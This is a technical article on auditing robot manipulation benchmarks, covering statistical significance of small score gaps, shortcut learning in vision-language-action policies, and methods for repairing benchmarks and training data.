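| SimplerEnv | 0.0% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, plain scenes | 60.4% | 72.8% | 95.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, varied scenes | 59.4% | 72.8% | 96.1% |
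| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 49.6% | 79.2% |

On three of the four LIBERO suites, the probe comes within one point of the best result, so a high score on those suites is not evidence that a policy reads its instructions or that it needed a large model or robot pretraining. Long is a partial exception, because the best policy leads the probe by 6.4 points. The widely cited VLA in the LIBERO rows is the original OpenVLA, a weak baseline. *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) reports averages across the suites of 97.1% for OpenVLA's successor, OpenVLA-OFT, and 96.9% for π0.5, both below the probe's 97.6%.

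The CALVIN result is harder to interpret. CALVIN tests policies on wordings they did not see in training, but the probe receives the correct task number however the request is worded, so it never has to interpret the instruction. Its score of 3.24 shows how well a small policy can do once it knows the task, and is still 1.54 tasks below the best score.

### Tuning and the choice of checkpoint

Jiang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each LIBERO suite, tried several settings, and reported the best of several checkpoints (copies saved during training). They chose each checkpoint by its score on that same suite, because LIBERO has no separate validation set. They disclose this and argue that anyone using the benchmark can do the same. Using the last checkpoint instead lowers Spatial and Object by less than a point, but lowers Goal from 98.8% to 94.8% and Long from 92.4% to 88.0%. The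 average drops from 97.6% to 95.1%, about two points below the two VLAs.

Luck explains part of a four-point gap between the best checkpoint and the average. At a success rate of 95%, a score from 500 episodes has a standard error of about one point, so the best of ten equally good checkpoints would beat their average by about 1.5 points. The checkpoints therefore probably did differ in quality. One checkpoint that still scores well on fresh starting states is enough to show that a shortcut exists.

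Later work makes tuning seem a less likely explanation for the LIBERO result. *MINERVA* (2026) trained a policy from scratch, without language or even a pretrained image encoder. The policy kept solving standard LIBERO as the researchers shrank it to about half a million parameters. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) proposes a training-free probe that finds the demonstration states most similar to the current observation and combines the actions that followed them.

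### Comparing 99.0% with 99.8%

On Spatial, the best reported policy scores 99.8% and the probe 99.0%. With 500 episodes each, that is one failure against five. If the two policies were equally good, each of the six failures would be about equally likely to belong to either one. The chance that the better-looking policy has at most one of them is

(1 + 6)/2⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 0.11

The 1 counts the way to assign the second policy no failures, and the 6 counts the ways to assign it exactly one. An exact calculation with 500 episodes per policy also gives 0.11. This p-value is from a one-sided test of whether the second policy is better. The gap is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, so these scores cannot rule out that the policies are equal, though they don't show that they are.

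Results for each episode could add information if both policies faced the same 500 starting states. The auditor then ignores every start on which the policies agree and counts the rest. The exact McNemar test asks how often a fair coin would split those disagreements at least as unevenly. The totals allow only two cases:

| Where the better policy failed | Starts it gained | Starts it lost | Exact p | Large-sample p |
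|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a start the other policy also failed | 4 | 0 | 1/16 = 0.063 | 0.023 |
| On a start the other policy solved | 5 | 1 | 7/64 = 0.109 | 0.051 |

Even in the favourable case, the result is not significant at the 0.05 level on the exact test. A policy with no failures would have produced a significant result, since five gains and no losses give a p-value of 1/32, or 0.031.

The last column uses the test in Jiang and colleagues' audit, a paired Wald test that treats the result as roughly normal. When every disagreement falls in a different task, it reduces to

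Z = (gains − losses)/√(gains + losses)

and declares a gain when Z exceeds 1.645. Four gains and no losses give Z = 2. The normal approximation is poor with so few disagreements, which is why it can call a gap significant when the exact test does not.

Pairing helps much more when policies fail often. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a new policy with π0.5 on the same 10,030 episodes of LIBERO-Plus. The new policy succeeded on 661 episodes that π0.5 failed, and failed 484 that π0.5 solved. This raised the success rate from 84.4% to 86.2%, a gain of 1.8 points with a two-sided p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The p-value would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴ if calculated from the two success rates alone. Pairing more than halved the variance of the estimated gain, which is equivalent to running more than twice as many episodes without pairing.

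Two runs of the same policy from the same start can end differently. When Jiang and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO with a different processor, the simulator's states diverged in all ten tasks they compared. In one episode, the difference began at step 0, reached the camera images at step 54 and the actions at step 58, and changed the reward at step 88. An auditor who reruns a published policy should therefore run it twice and count how often the results differ.

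### What an average alone can prove

Most papers publish only an average, without the episode results, so Jiang and colleagues worked out the most and least favourable sets of outcomes that would produce each pair of published scores. A gain is provably significant if even the least favourable set passes the test, and it cannot be significant if even the most favourable set fails.

If an earlier policy scores 97.0% on LIBERO's 2,000 episodes (50 for each of 40 tasks), then by their formulas a gain of one or two episodes is never significant, and a gain of at least 17 episodes, or 0.85 points, always is. For gains in between, significance depends on which episodes each policy failed. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six models average between 96.52% and 98.10% on LIBERO, and two of them, FastWAM and OpenPI, differ by 0.03 points, which is less than one episode in 2,000.

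| Benchmark | Claimed gains that are provably significant |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

The other 80% of LIBERO claims are not all false, and many could turn out to be significant if their authors released the result of every episode. RoboCasa and RoboTwin have higher shares partly because they have fewer published results, which leaves larger gaps between successive records.

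Two choices in the audit favour the papers' claims of improvement. Jiang and colleagues compared each new policy with the previous best that its own paper listed, even when someone had published a higher score. They also used a large-sample test, which is lenient when success rates are near 100%. It treats a rise from 99.4% to 100% on 500 episodes as significant, although three gains and no losses have an exact p-value of 1/8.

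Testing many policies also makes false positives more likely. If 79 papers a month each tested an improvement that was not real, about four would pass at the 0.05 level by chance. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), which compares 14 policies on the same cases, applies the Holm correction. This method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, then relaxes the threshold step by step for the others. Comparing every pair of 14 policies takes 91 tests, so the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.00055.

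### How many episodes a one-point gain needs

An auditor can calculate the required sample in advance. Suppose the old policy succeeds with probability p and the new one with probability q, and each faces its own random starts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at a one-sided level of 0.05, each policy needs about

n = 6.18 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(q − p)²

episodes. The constant is (1.645 + 0.842)², where 1.645 sets the significance level and 0.842 the 80% chance.

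| Gain to detect | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|
| 98% to 99% | 1,800 |
| 97% to 98% | 3,000 |
| 90% to 91% | 10,600 |
| 50% to 51% | 30,900 |

A single LIBERO suite has 500 episodes, which is too few for any of these. Testing both policies from the same starts reduces the number of episodes needed, most of all when the new policy fixes some failures and adds none. Five such fixes are enough for significance. If they occur on 1% of starts, about 670 episodes give an 80% chance of seeing at least five, while 500 episodes give a 56% chance.

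Individual tasks need more episodes than benchmarks usually run. *RoboLab* (2026) uses ten episodes per task and warns that this gives a success rate near 50% a 95% interval of about ±30 points. It recommends at least 100 episodes for comparing policies on single tasks, which narrows the interval to ±10 points. Even 100 is a bare minimum, because distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 60% one on a single task takes about 300 episodes per policy when the policies are run from separate starts.

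On real robots, even 100 episodes per task may be too many to run. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a test that lets evaluators check results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Doing this with an ordinary test is misleading, because each check is another chance to cross the significance threshold by luck. The paper also finds that partial-credit scores distinguish between policies sooner than pass/fail scores do.

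None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs. A significant result shows that one trained network beats another, but the same method trained again from a different random seed may do better or worse. *MINERVA* found that changing only the seed shifted its LIBERO scores by up to about one point either way. In the comparison with latent lookahead, the gain on LIBERO-Plus's Goal suite was positive for all three additional seeds but significant for only one. A claim about a method needs several training runs of each policy as well as enough episodes.

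### Moving blocks within the training range

A statistically reliable gap can still reflect a fit to the test's peculiarities. CALVIN's most common protocol trains on three table scenes and tests on a fourth. During training, the coloured blocks can start anywhere within a range, but the official test always puts them in the same places. Jiang and colleagues sampled the blocks' starting poses from the training range, kept everything else fixed and ran the same 1,000 chains of tasks.

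| Policy | Tasks completed, official | Tasks completed, resampled | All five done, official | All five done, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 70.9% | 45.9% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 43.1% | 29.6% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 20.9% | 14.5% |

X-VLA's loss of 1.03 tasks (95% interval 0.89 to 1.16) is too large to be due to chance, and unfamiliar poses are an unlikely cause. The policies may have come to depend on the official layout because researchers repeatedly kept the designs and checkpoints that did well on it.

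Jiang and colleagues add that later policies show greater drops, but this depends on how the drop is measured. As a share of the original score, the three losses are similar, at 25%, 23% and 21%. But if we assume each task in a chain succeeds with the same probability, X-VLA's failure rate per task rises from 6.6% to 14.4%, while RoboFlamingo's rises only from 27% to 32%. Three policies are too few to decide which measure describes the drops better.

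The resampled layouts could also be harder in themselves, for instance because some blocks are more awkward to reach. Testing both sets of layouts with a controller that is given the blocks' true positions would check this.

On SimplerEnv, the researchers altered a task in which the arm puts a green block on a yellow one. They swapped the two colours in the instruction, raised the blocks on supports, or drew new positions for the blocks and the arm.

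| Test | X-VLA | Dexbotic | InternVLA-M1 | CogACT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official starts | 59.7% | 44.8% | 25.3% | 20.8% |
| Colours reversed | 53.1% | 47.6% | 16.0% | 9.7% |
| Blocks raised | 31.3% | 27.4% | 20.8% | 22.2% |
| Positions redrawn | 55.6% | 38.9% | 16.0% | 10.8% |

The two stronger policies did much worse with raised blocks. The benchmark's single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that these policies act as if every block sits on the table. The argument that raised blocks are familiar from training is fairly weak, since it relies on how many demonstrations mention blocks, cubes or towers.

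The intervals for this experiment are also too narrow, because the 288 episodes behind each official score are 12 repeats of only 24 starting states. If every repeat of a starting state had the same outcome, the effective sample size would be 24. X-VLA's 28-point drop would then be about two standard errors, and the weaker policies' drops of 9 to 11 points could easily be due to chance.

Drawing new test episodes by the official procedure changed scores little. On LIBERO, the scores of three VLAs changed by less than a point over 10,000 new episodes each, and on CALVIN, new chains of tasks changed the average by at most 0.11. The policies had therefore not memorised individual test episodes, but on CALVIN they had fitted the narrow range from which all official episodes are drawn.

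### Object positions that never vary

A follow-up audit, *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training* (Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, posted August 2026), found that LIBERO's Object suite tests a narrower range of target positions than its task files specify. The files allow the target to start anywhere in a square 5 cm on a side. In the 50 starting states that come with the benchmark, however, the target always starts at the same point in six of the ten tasks, and its positions span at most 1.9 cm in the other four. The other three suites use the full regions specified in their files.

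For one Object task, Allada and colleagues wrote a controller that looks up the target's average position by task number and receives no image or instruction. It succeeded in 25 of 30 official episodes. When they drew the target's position from the full square, it succeeded in 10 of 30, with 17 episodes changing from success to failure and 2 from failure to success (two-sided p = 0.0007). As a control, which the CALVIN experiment lacks, they gave the same controller the true position. It succeeded in all 30 new episodes, so the new starts were not simply harder.

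The result shows that a lookup by position can succeed on this task, but not that any trained policy uses one. It also makes the starting positions of the fresh LIBERO episodes in the larger audit important. If those positions filled the 5 cm squares, the VLAs' steady scores suggest that the models cope with positions the official states never use. If the episodes repeated the frozen positions, the test could not have revealed a dependence on them. Measuring the spread of the fresh starting positions would show which is the case.

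### Training next to the test

SimplerEnv lets researchers estimate how a policy for a real robot would perform without running the robot. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced it and compared simulated and real scores for policies such as RT-1-X and Octo. The audit uses the WidowX robot arm setup, for which policies are usually trained on recordings of a real arm. People therefore read a high score as a sign that the policy can cross the gap between real and simulated images.

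The rules do not restrict the training data, so a policy can avoid that gap. Jiang and colleagues wrote a script that solved the four WidowX tasks in the simulator and recorded 120 demonstrations of each. They recorded five demonstrations around each of the test's 24 fixed starts per task, shifting the objects by about 2.5 millimetres and turning them by up to 15°. They then trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task.

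| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Stack the blocks | 24 of 24 |
| Carrot | 23 of 24 |
| Spoon | 21 of 24 |
| Eggplant | 23 of 24 |
| Total | 91 of 96 (94.8%) |

X-VLA, with 900 million parameters and broad pretraining, has a reported score of 95.8%, or 92 of the 96 test starts. The small policies were trained on almost exactly the test conditions, so their score is no evidence that they would work anywhere else. The researchers also revised the script until it produced a high-scoring policy, and they present the result only as proof that such a policy exists. It doesn't show that X-VLA reached its score the same way. To interpret a SimplerEnv score, a reader needs to know where the training data came from and how closely it matches the test starts.

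### When the probe fails

Jiang and colleagues take the probe's low scores on SimplerEnv, RoboTwin and RoboCasa as a sign that these benchmarks lack a shortcut, but their own experiment contradicts this for SimplerEnv. The probe scored 0.0% after training on the real recordings, while smaller networks of the same basic design scored 94.8% after training in the simulator. Small networks can therefore learn these tasks, and the 0.0% most likely reflects the difference between real and simulated images. The score also doesn't test whether the probe can do without language, because the real recordings have no fixed list of instructions and this version of the probe had to read the instructions through a pretrained text encoder.

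Flaws in the training data can also hold a probe back. On CALVIN, the probe did slightly worse when it was trained and tested in the same scene than when it had to transfer to a new one. Jiang and colleagues trace this to recordings that begin partway through a movement, with the gripper already above the block, which gave the probe no examples of the approach. Octo, a policy with the same 0.09 billion parameters as the probe, averages only 75.1% on LIBERO, according to *Flowing With Purpose* (2026). An auditor who tested LIBERO only with a small model that performed like Octo would have missed the shortcut. A failed probe shows only that this design, with this data and tuning, did not reach the score.

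Scores on individual RoboTwin tasks also differ widely from the 60.4% average. In plain scenes, the probe scored at least 95% on nine of the 50 tasks, including lifting a pot, opening a laptop and shaking a bottle, but only 6% on moving a stapler to a pad. A high score on those nine tasks is no evidence that a policy reads instructions. The probe also scored 79% on placing an object on a stand and 83% on clicking a bell, but the success checks for both tasks accept unfinished attempts, so some of those successes may not be real.

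## Tracing a shortcut to its source and checking the repair

People usually collect robot demonstrations one task at a time, arranging a scene, fixing a camera and recording the task many times. Each task therefore has its own background, viewpoint and arm movements, and a policy can use any of these to identify the task. An auditor who has found a shortcut should first check which features occurred together in the training data.

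In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of shortcuts in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many separate projects. By their measure, the images within each of the 27 sub-datasets they examined were several orders of magnitude less diverse than those in ordinary image collections, and the sub-datasets barely overlapped. This likely explains why three policies trained on the collection all went to pick up a coke can when the instruction was "put the spoon on the towel". The coke can task occurs only in a different sub-dataset.

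### A worked example with two tasks

Suppose a robot learns to put a block on a mat to its left or on a mat to its right, from 200 demonstrations of each task. Both mats are always in view, but every "left" demonstration has a brown background and every "right" one a white background. The uncertainty about the task T that remains after seeing the background B is the conditional entropy

H(T | B) = −Σ p(b) Σ p(t | b) log₂ p(t | b)

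where the first sum runs over backgrounds and the second over tasks. The table shows what happens as the collectors record more of each task against the other background.

| "Left" on brown | "Left" on white | Uncertainty about the task | Correct guesses from the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 bits | 100% |
| 180 | 20 | 0.47 bits | 90% |
| 150 | 50 | 0.81 bits | 75% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 bit | 50% |

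The "right" demonstrations mirror these numbers. In the first row, the instruction adds no information beyond what the background provides. Mixing 10% of the recordings restores almost half of the missing bit, but a policy that relies on the background would still choose the correct mat in 90% of the training data. The background is useless for predicting the correct mat only in the last row.

Adding variety within each project helps less than it may seem. For two sub-datasets that share no tasks and no backgrounds, Xing and colleagues derive a normalised measure of how strongly task and background are linked:

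link = 4/(C + 4)

C is the sum of four entropies, one for the tasks and one for the backgrounds in each of the two sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset has one task and one background, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each has four tasks freely mixed with four backgrounds, C is 8 bits and the link falls to 0.33. But the background still reveals which sub-dataset a recording came from, which narrows the possible tasks from eight to four. Removing that clue requires tasks or backgrounds that both sub-datasets share.

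More varied training data can make the problem worse. Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera viewpoints in a LIBERO training set from two to ten by giving each task its own viewpoint. Because each viewpoint then identified a task, the success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, fell to zero on new pairings of task and viewpoint.

### Confirming the cause

The auditor can find possible sources of a shortcut by tabulating which scenes, cameras and starting positions occur with each task in the training data. To confirm that one of these pairings is the source, the auditor changes it in the data, retrains the policy and repeats the test that exposed the shortcut.

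Xing and colleagues tested repairs for a shortcut on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0 on one object filmed from camera A and another filmed from camera B, then swapped the cameras. The shortcut measure, a human-scored rating of how often the policy did the wrong task, was 0.6, and the policy succeeded in 20% of attempts. They then added demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both cameras. The shortcut measure fell to 0 and success rose to 75%, although neither of the first two objects had changed cameras in training. If the third object makes up half of the recordings from each camera, knowing the camera leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the task, up from 0. Generating artificial images from the other camera's viewpoint, which needs no new recordings, reduced the shortcut measure from 0.6 to 0.15 and raised success from 20% to 55%.

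An auditor can find out how much of a benchmark has this problem by training a policy without instructions. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LangForce* on all four LIBERO suites together. Their policy scored 90.2% on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, but only 9.8% on Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. With instructions, the same design scored between 92.0% and 98.8% on every suite. On 24 RoboCasa tasks, the average was 44.7% without instructions and 47.8% with them, so most of the score there isn't evidence that the policy follows instructions either.

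A shortcut can also arise when the correct decision never varies in the data. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes and then lifts in every successful demonstration. A policy can learn to lift after closing without checking whether it holds anything. New backgrounds or better instructions would not correct this, because the recordings contain no case in which the arm should do something else. The repair requires new recordings that show what the robot should do after an empty grasp.

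Shortcuts depend on the model as well as the data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same two LIBERO tasks, with each task shown from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. π0 attempted the task originally paired with the viewpoint in 99% of episodes, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did. SmolVLA still succeeded in only 10% of episodes, so its failures had some other cause. Replacing SmolVLA's pretrained vision-language model was enough to make the shortcut appear. An auditor therefore can't clear a new model by citing a test of an older model trained on the same data.

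### Repairing the benchmark

The most direct repair is to put several goals in each scene. If a scene has k equally frequent tasks, a policy that ignores the instruction and does one of them succeeds in at most 1/k of the episodes. Hou and Zhao built LangGap, their extension of LIBERO, on this principle. The limit holds only if each episode ends when the robot completes any of the tasks. Otherwise, a policy could work through them in turn until it reached the right one. However, every new task needs a feasibility check and a success check.

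Randomised starts make a remembered path less useful, as sticky actions do in Atari games. The designer must draw the starting positions independently of the task, or the positions will reveal which task it is, as the ten viewpoints did. The range should also be wide enough that no single path works from every start, and the stored starting states should fill that range, which they do not in LIBERO's Object suite. The designer can check both by replaying recorded actions from the new starts. Wider ranges usually require more demonstrations, and a policy's score may fall because the task has become harder.

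Held-out instructions test whether a policy can do more than recognise familiar sentences. Hou and Zhao provide training demonstrations for 16 of their 59 new tasks and use the other 43, set in the same scenes, for testing. For a failure on a held-out task to be informative, the training data should teach the parts of that task separately. The Spatial suite does not do this for destinations, because all its demonstrations end at the plate.

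Training on the new tasks does not necessarily solve the problem. Hou and Zhao fine-tuned π0.5 on one new task and raised its success rate on that task from 3.75% to 90%, which they attribute to memorisation. A policy trained on five new tasks and one official task reached 28% on the five, but adding the other official tasks to the training set lowered this to 4%. Both runs had 200,000 training steps, so the second probably trained much less on the new tasks, which may explain part of the drop. The policy from the second run scored 22.8% on all 59 new tasks and 89.5% on the official tasks, compared with 21.4% and 93.8% for the original π0.5.

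### Making the image less sufficient during training

When collecting new data is too expensive, researchers can change the training objective. LangForce rewards an action for being more likely with the instruction than without it:

reward = log₂ π(a | v, ℓ) − log₂ p(a | v)

Here a is the action, v the image and ℓ the instruction. In the two-mat example, suppose the policy moves left with probability 0.95 after reading "left". The reward is 0 if the background alone gives that same probability, and log₂(0.95/0.5) = 0.93 bits if the image alone gives only 0.5.

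Lian and colleagues implement this with 64 trainable tokens, which carry all the information from the vision-language model to the part that generates movements. Because the model reads its input in order, tokens placed before the instruction can draw only on the image, while tokens placed after it can draw on both. Training uses both orders and adds a term that favors image-only tokens that make the instruction easier to predict. When the robot runs, the tokens always come after the instruction, so the method adds computation only during training.

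| Benchmark | Same design without LangForce | With LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 99.4% |

The extra term accounts for only part of the gain, since the two-order design reached 61.3% on SimplerEnv without it. The theory does not fully explain the rest, because tokens computed from the image alone cannot add information about the instruction beyond what the image contains. Higher success on SimplerEnv also does not show that the arm follows instructions, because each of the four scenes has only one official task. Swapping the instruction would test this more directly.

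Gerigk and colleagues instead try to make visual cues unreliable, a method they call task scrubbing. During training, a small classifier predicts the task from the policy's visual features. The classifier learns from its errors as usual, but the training algorithm reverses the error signal before it reaches the visual part of the policy, so that part changes in ways that make the classifier fail. Because the visual clues to the task keep shifting, the instruction becomes a more reliable way to identify it.

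They tested the method on the two LIBERO viewpoints and on a RoboTwin task similar to the two-mat example, with 200 demonstrations for each side. A crossed episode combines one task's instruction with the other task's visual cue. Each arrow goes from the result with ordinary training to the result with scrubbing, both averaged over three training runs.

| Policy and test | Success, crossed | Follows the cue, crossed | Success, original pairings |
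|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, LIBERO | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| π0, LIBERO | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| π0, RoboTwin | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 85% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 97% → 57% |

Scrubbing left the cue in the visual features, and a simple classifier could still identify the task from them after training, but most of the policies no longer acted on the cue. π0 stopped following the viewpoint altogether but failed more than half of the crossed LIBERO episodes in other ways. The repair was less reliable for π0.5. One of its three LIBERO runs still followed the viewpoint in about 90% of crossed episodes, and π0.5's success on the original pairings fell on both benchmarks.

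The method needs task labels, and so far Gerigk and colleagues have tested it only on pairs of tasks. They also chose the scrubbing strength separately for each model and setting, partly based on success in crossed episodes. The crossed scores may therefore be somewhat too high, and a cue not used for tuning would provide a fairer test.

### Training with distractors, captions and failures

PerturBot changes the training examples in three ways. The first uses an image-editing model to insert an irrelevant object into the wrist camera's view, away from the gripper's path, so the recorded movement remains correct. The second adds detailed captions describing which object the hand grasps, where, and what it does. The third adds 400 recordings of random movements and deliberate failures, cut into short segments and labelled with what the arm actually did.

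Liu and colleagues tested these changes with π0.5 on 50 real pick-and-place cases, using new arrangements of six objects and three containers. They also ran two probes of 50 trials each. In one, they placed a distracting object near the wrist camera, and in the other, they made the gripper close on nothing.

| Training | Success | Reached for the distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
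| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Edited wrist images | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| Detailed captions | 54% | 62% | 78% |
| Random and failed movements | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| All three changes | 84% | 20% | 24% |
| Wrist camera removed | 26% | 12% | 88% |

Doubling the ordinary demonstrations barely affected either shortcut, which is expected if the new recordings repeat the same pairings. The edited images mainly reduced reaching for the distractor, and the failed movements mainly reduced empty lifts. With 50 cases, the 95% interval for the full method's success rate is about 10 points either way, so the gain over ordinary fine-tuning is probably too large to be due to chance.

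Success also depended on where the distractors appeared. It fell to 40% when the researchers placed them anywhere in the wrist view, including in the gripper's path, because the recorded movement was sometimes wrong for the edited scene. The captions helped when the verb changed. In simulated tests that paired a familiar object with a different verb, the full method followed the instruction in 71% of trials, compared with 45% without the captions and 36% for ordinary fine-tuning.

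The gains require the 400 extra recordings, and someone has to screen the image edits and check the captions. The failed movements also contain no successful recoveries. A policy can learn from them not to lift an empty gripper, but it would need demonstrations of second attempts to learn to try again.

### When a repair is a false pass

The policy without a wrist camera reaches for the distractor least often of any in the table, at 12%, so it looks best by that measure alone, but it is the worst at the task. Liu and colleagues exposed the problem with a second test, in which the instruction named the former distractor as the target.

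| Policy | Picked it as a distractor | Picked it when instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68% | 88% |
| PerturBot | 20% | 90% |
| Wrist camera removed | 12% | 48% |

PerturBot made the policy less distractible without making it worse at finding the object. Removing the camera reduced distraction even further but made the policy much worse at finding the object. A repaired policy, like any other, therefore needs to be tested on both distractibility and the ability to find the object.

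Measurements inside the network can give a false pass too. Gerigk and colleagues define a policy's language share as

language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|)

where S_L is how far the internal representation of the action moves when the instruction changes, and S_V is how far it moves when the visual cue changes. They tried raising this share directly, by penalising the network for attending to the image. The share rose above 90% in every model, but on crossed LIBERO episodes π0 still followed the cue 68% of the time and π0.5 79% of the time.

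As evidence for their repair, Lian and colleagues also measure how uncertain the model is about the instruction after seeing a Goal scene. They report 9.47 nats per token with LangForce and 8.51 without it. A nat is a unit of information like the bit, and a token is a word or part of one. Goal has only ten instructions, so a model that assigned equal probability to all ten would have an uncertainty of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, for the whole sentence. Values this high mostly reflect how poorly both models predict the wording, so the increase is not clear evidence that the repair worked.

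### A score for both halves of the test

Liu and colleagues propose GroundFscore, which combines stability under irrelevant changes with responsiveness to relevant ones. It compares the actions a policy predicts before and after an edit to its input, so the robot does not have to move. The calculation has three steps:

1. Make edits that should leave the action unchanged, such as adding a decoy or rewording the request. R is the average change in the predicted action, as a fraction of the size of the correct action.
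2. Make edits that should change the action in a known way, such as moving the target or naming another object. S is the average fraction of the required change that the policy makes.
3. Limit both numbers to between 0 and 1, then calculate

GroundFscore = 2S(1 − R) / [S + (1 − R)]

A policy with R = 0.1 and S = 0.6 scores 0.72. One that responds equally well to relevant edits but also reacts strongly to irrelevant ones (R = 0.9) scores 0.17. A policy that ignores the input has R = 0 and S = 0 and scores 0. PerturBot scored 0.62 for visual edits, 0.57 for language edits and 0.53 for edits to the arm's state, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.28, 0.24 and 0.19. The score saves robot trials but still needs expert recordings, because step 2 requires the correct action both before and after each edit.

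Liu and colleagues checked GroundFscore against failures in real trials designed to expose shortcuts. Across 36 trained policies, those with higher scores tended to fail less (rank correlation 0.72, 95% interval 0.49 to 0.86). The correlation was 0.31 for ordinary task success, 0.44 for stability alone and 0.38 for responsiveness alone.

This is promising, but the researchers validated their own measure on policies they had trained. The 36 policies came from only 12 training conditions with three runs each, all based on π0.5 and tested on one type of task. Several conditions included the same changes that PerturBot makes to improve both the score and the trial results. The correlation also depends on which failures are counted. On the distractor and empty-grasp probes, the policy without a wrist camera fails less often than the policy with ordinary fine-tuning (an average of 50% against 75%),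 although its GroundFscore is slightly lower. A stronger test would have another group predict the failures of different robots and models before running the trials.

### What a benchmark paper should report

A repair can open a new shortcut, so the designer should run every test again on the repaired version. At a minimum, a benchmark paper should report:

1. The capability claim in one sentence, and the observations that must affect the policy's actions if it is true.
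2. The floor score from simple policies, with the time and number of attempts spent on tuning them.
3. The best score of a fixed or replayed action sequence on fresh starts, and the time between observations for each trained policy.
4. The score of a separately tuned policy retrained without each input that the claim requires.
5. Results for changes that should alter the action and changes that should not, including which wrong task the policy did.
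6. The false-pass and false-failure rates of the success check, and the results of rerunning winning policies with different physics.
7. The score with the supposed learner removed or replaced, if software or an experimenter could be doing part of the task.
8. The number of episodes, distinct starting states and training runs, with the outcome of every episode.
9. A table showing which tasks occur with which scenes, cameras and starting positions in the training and test data.
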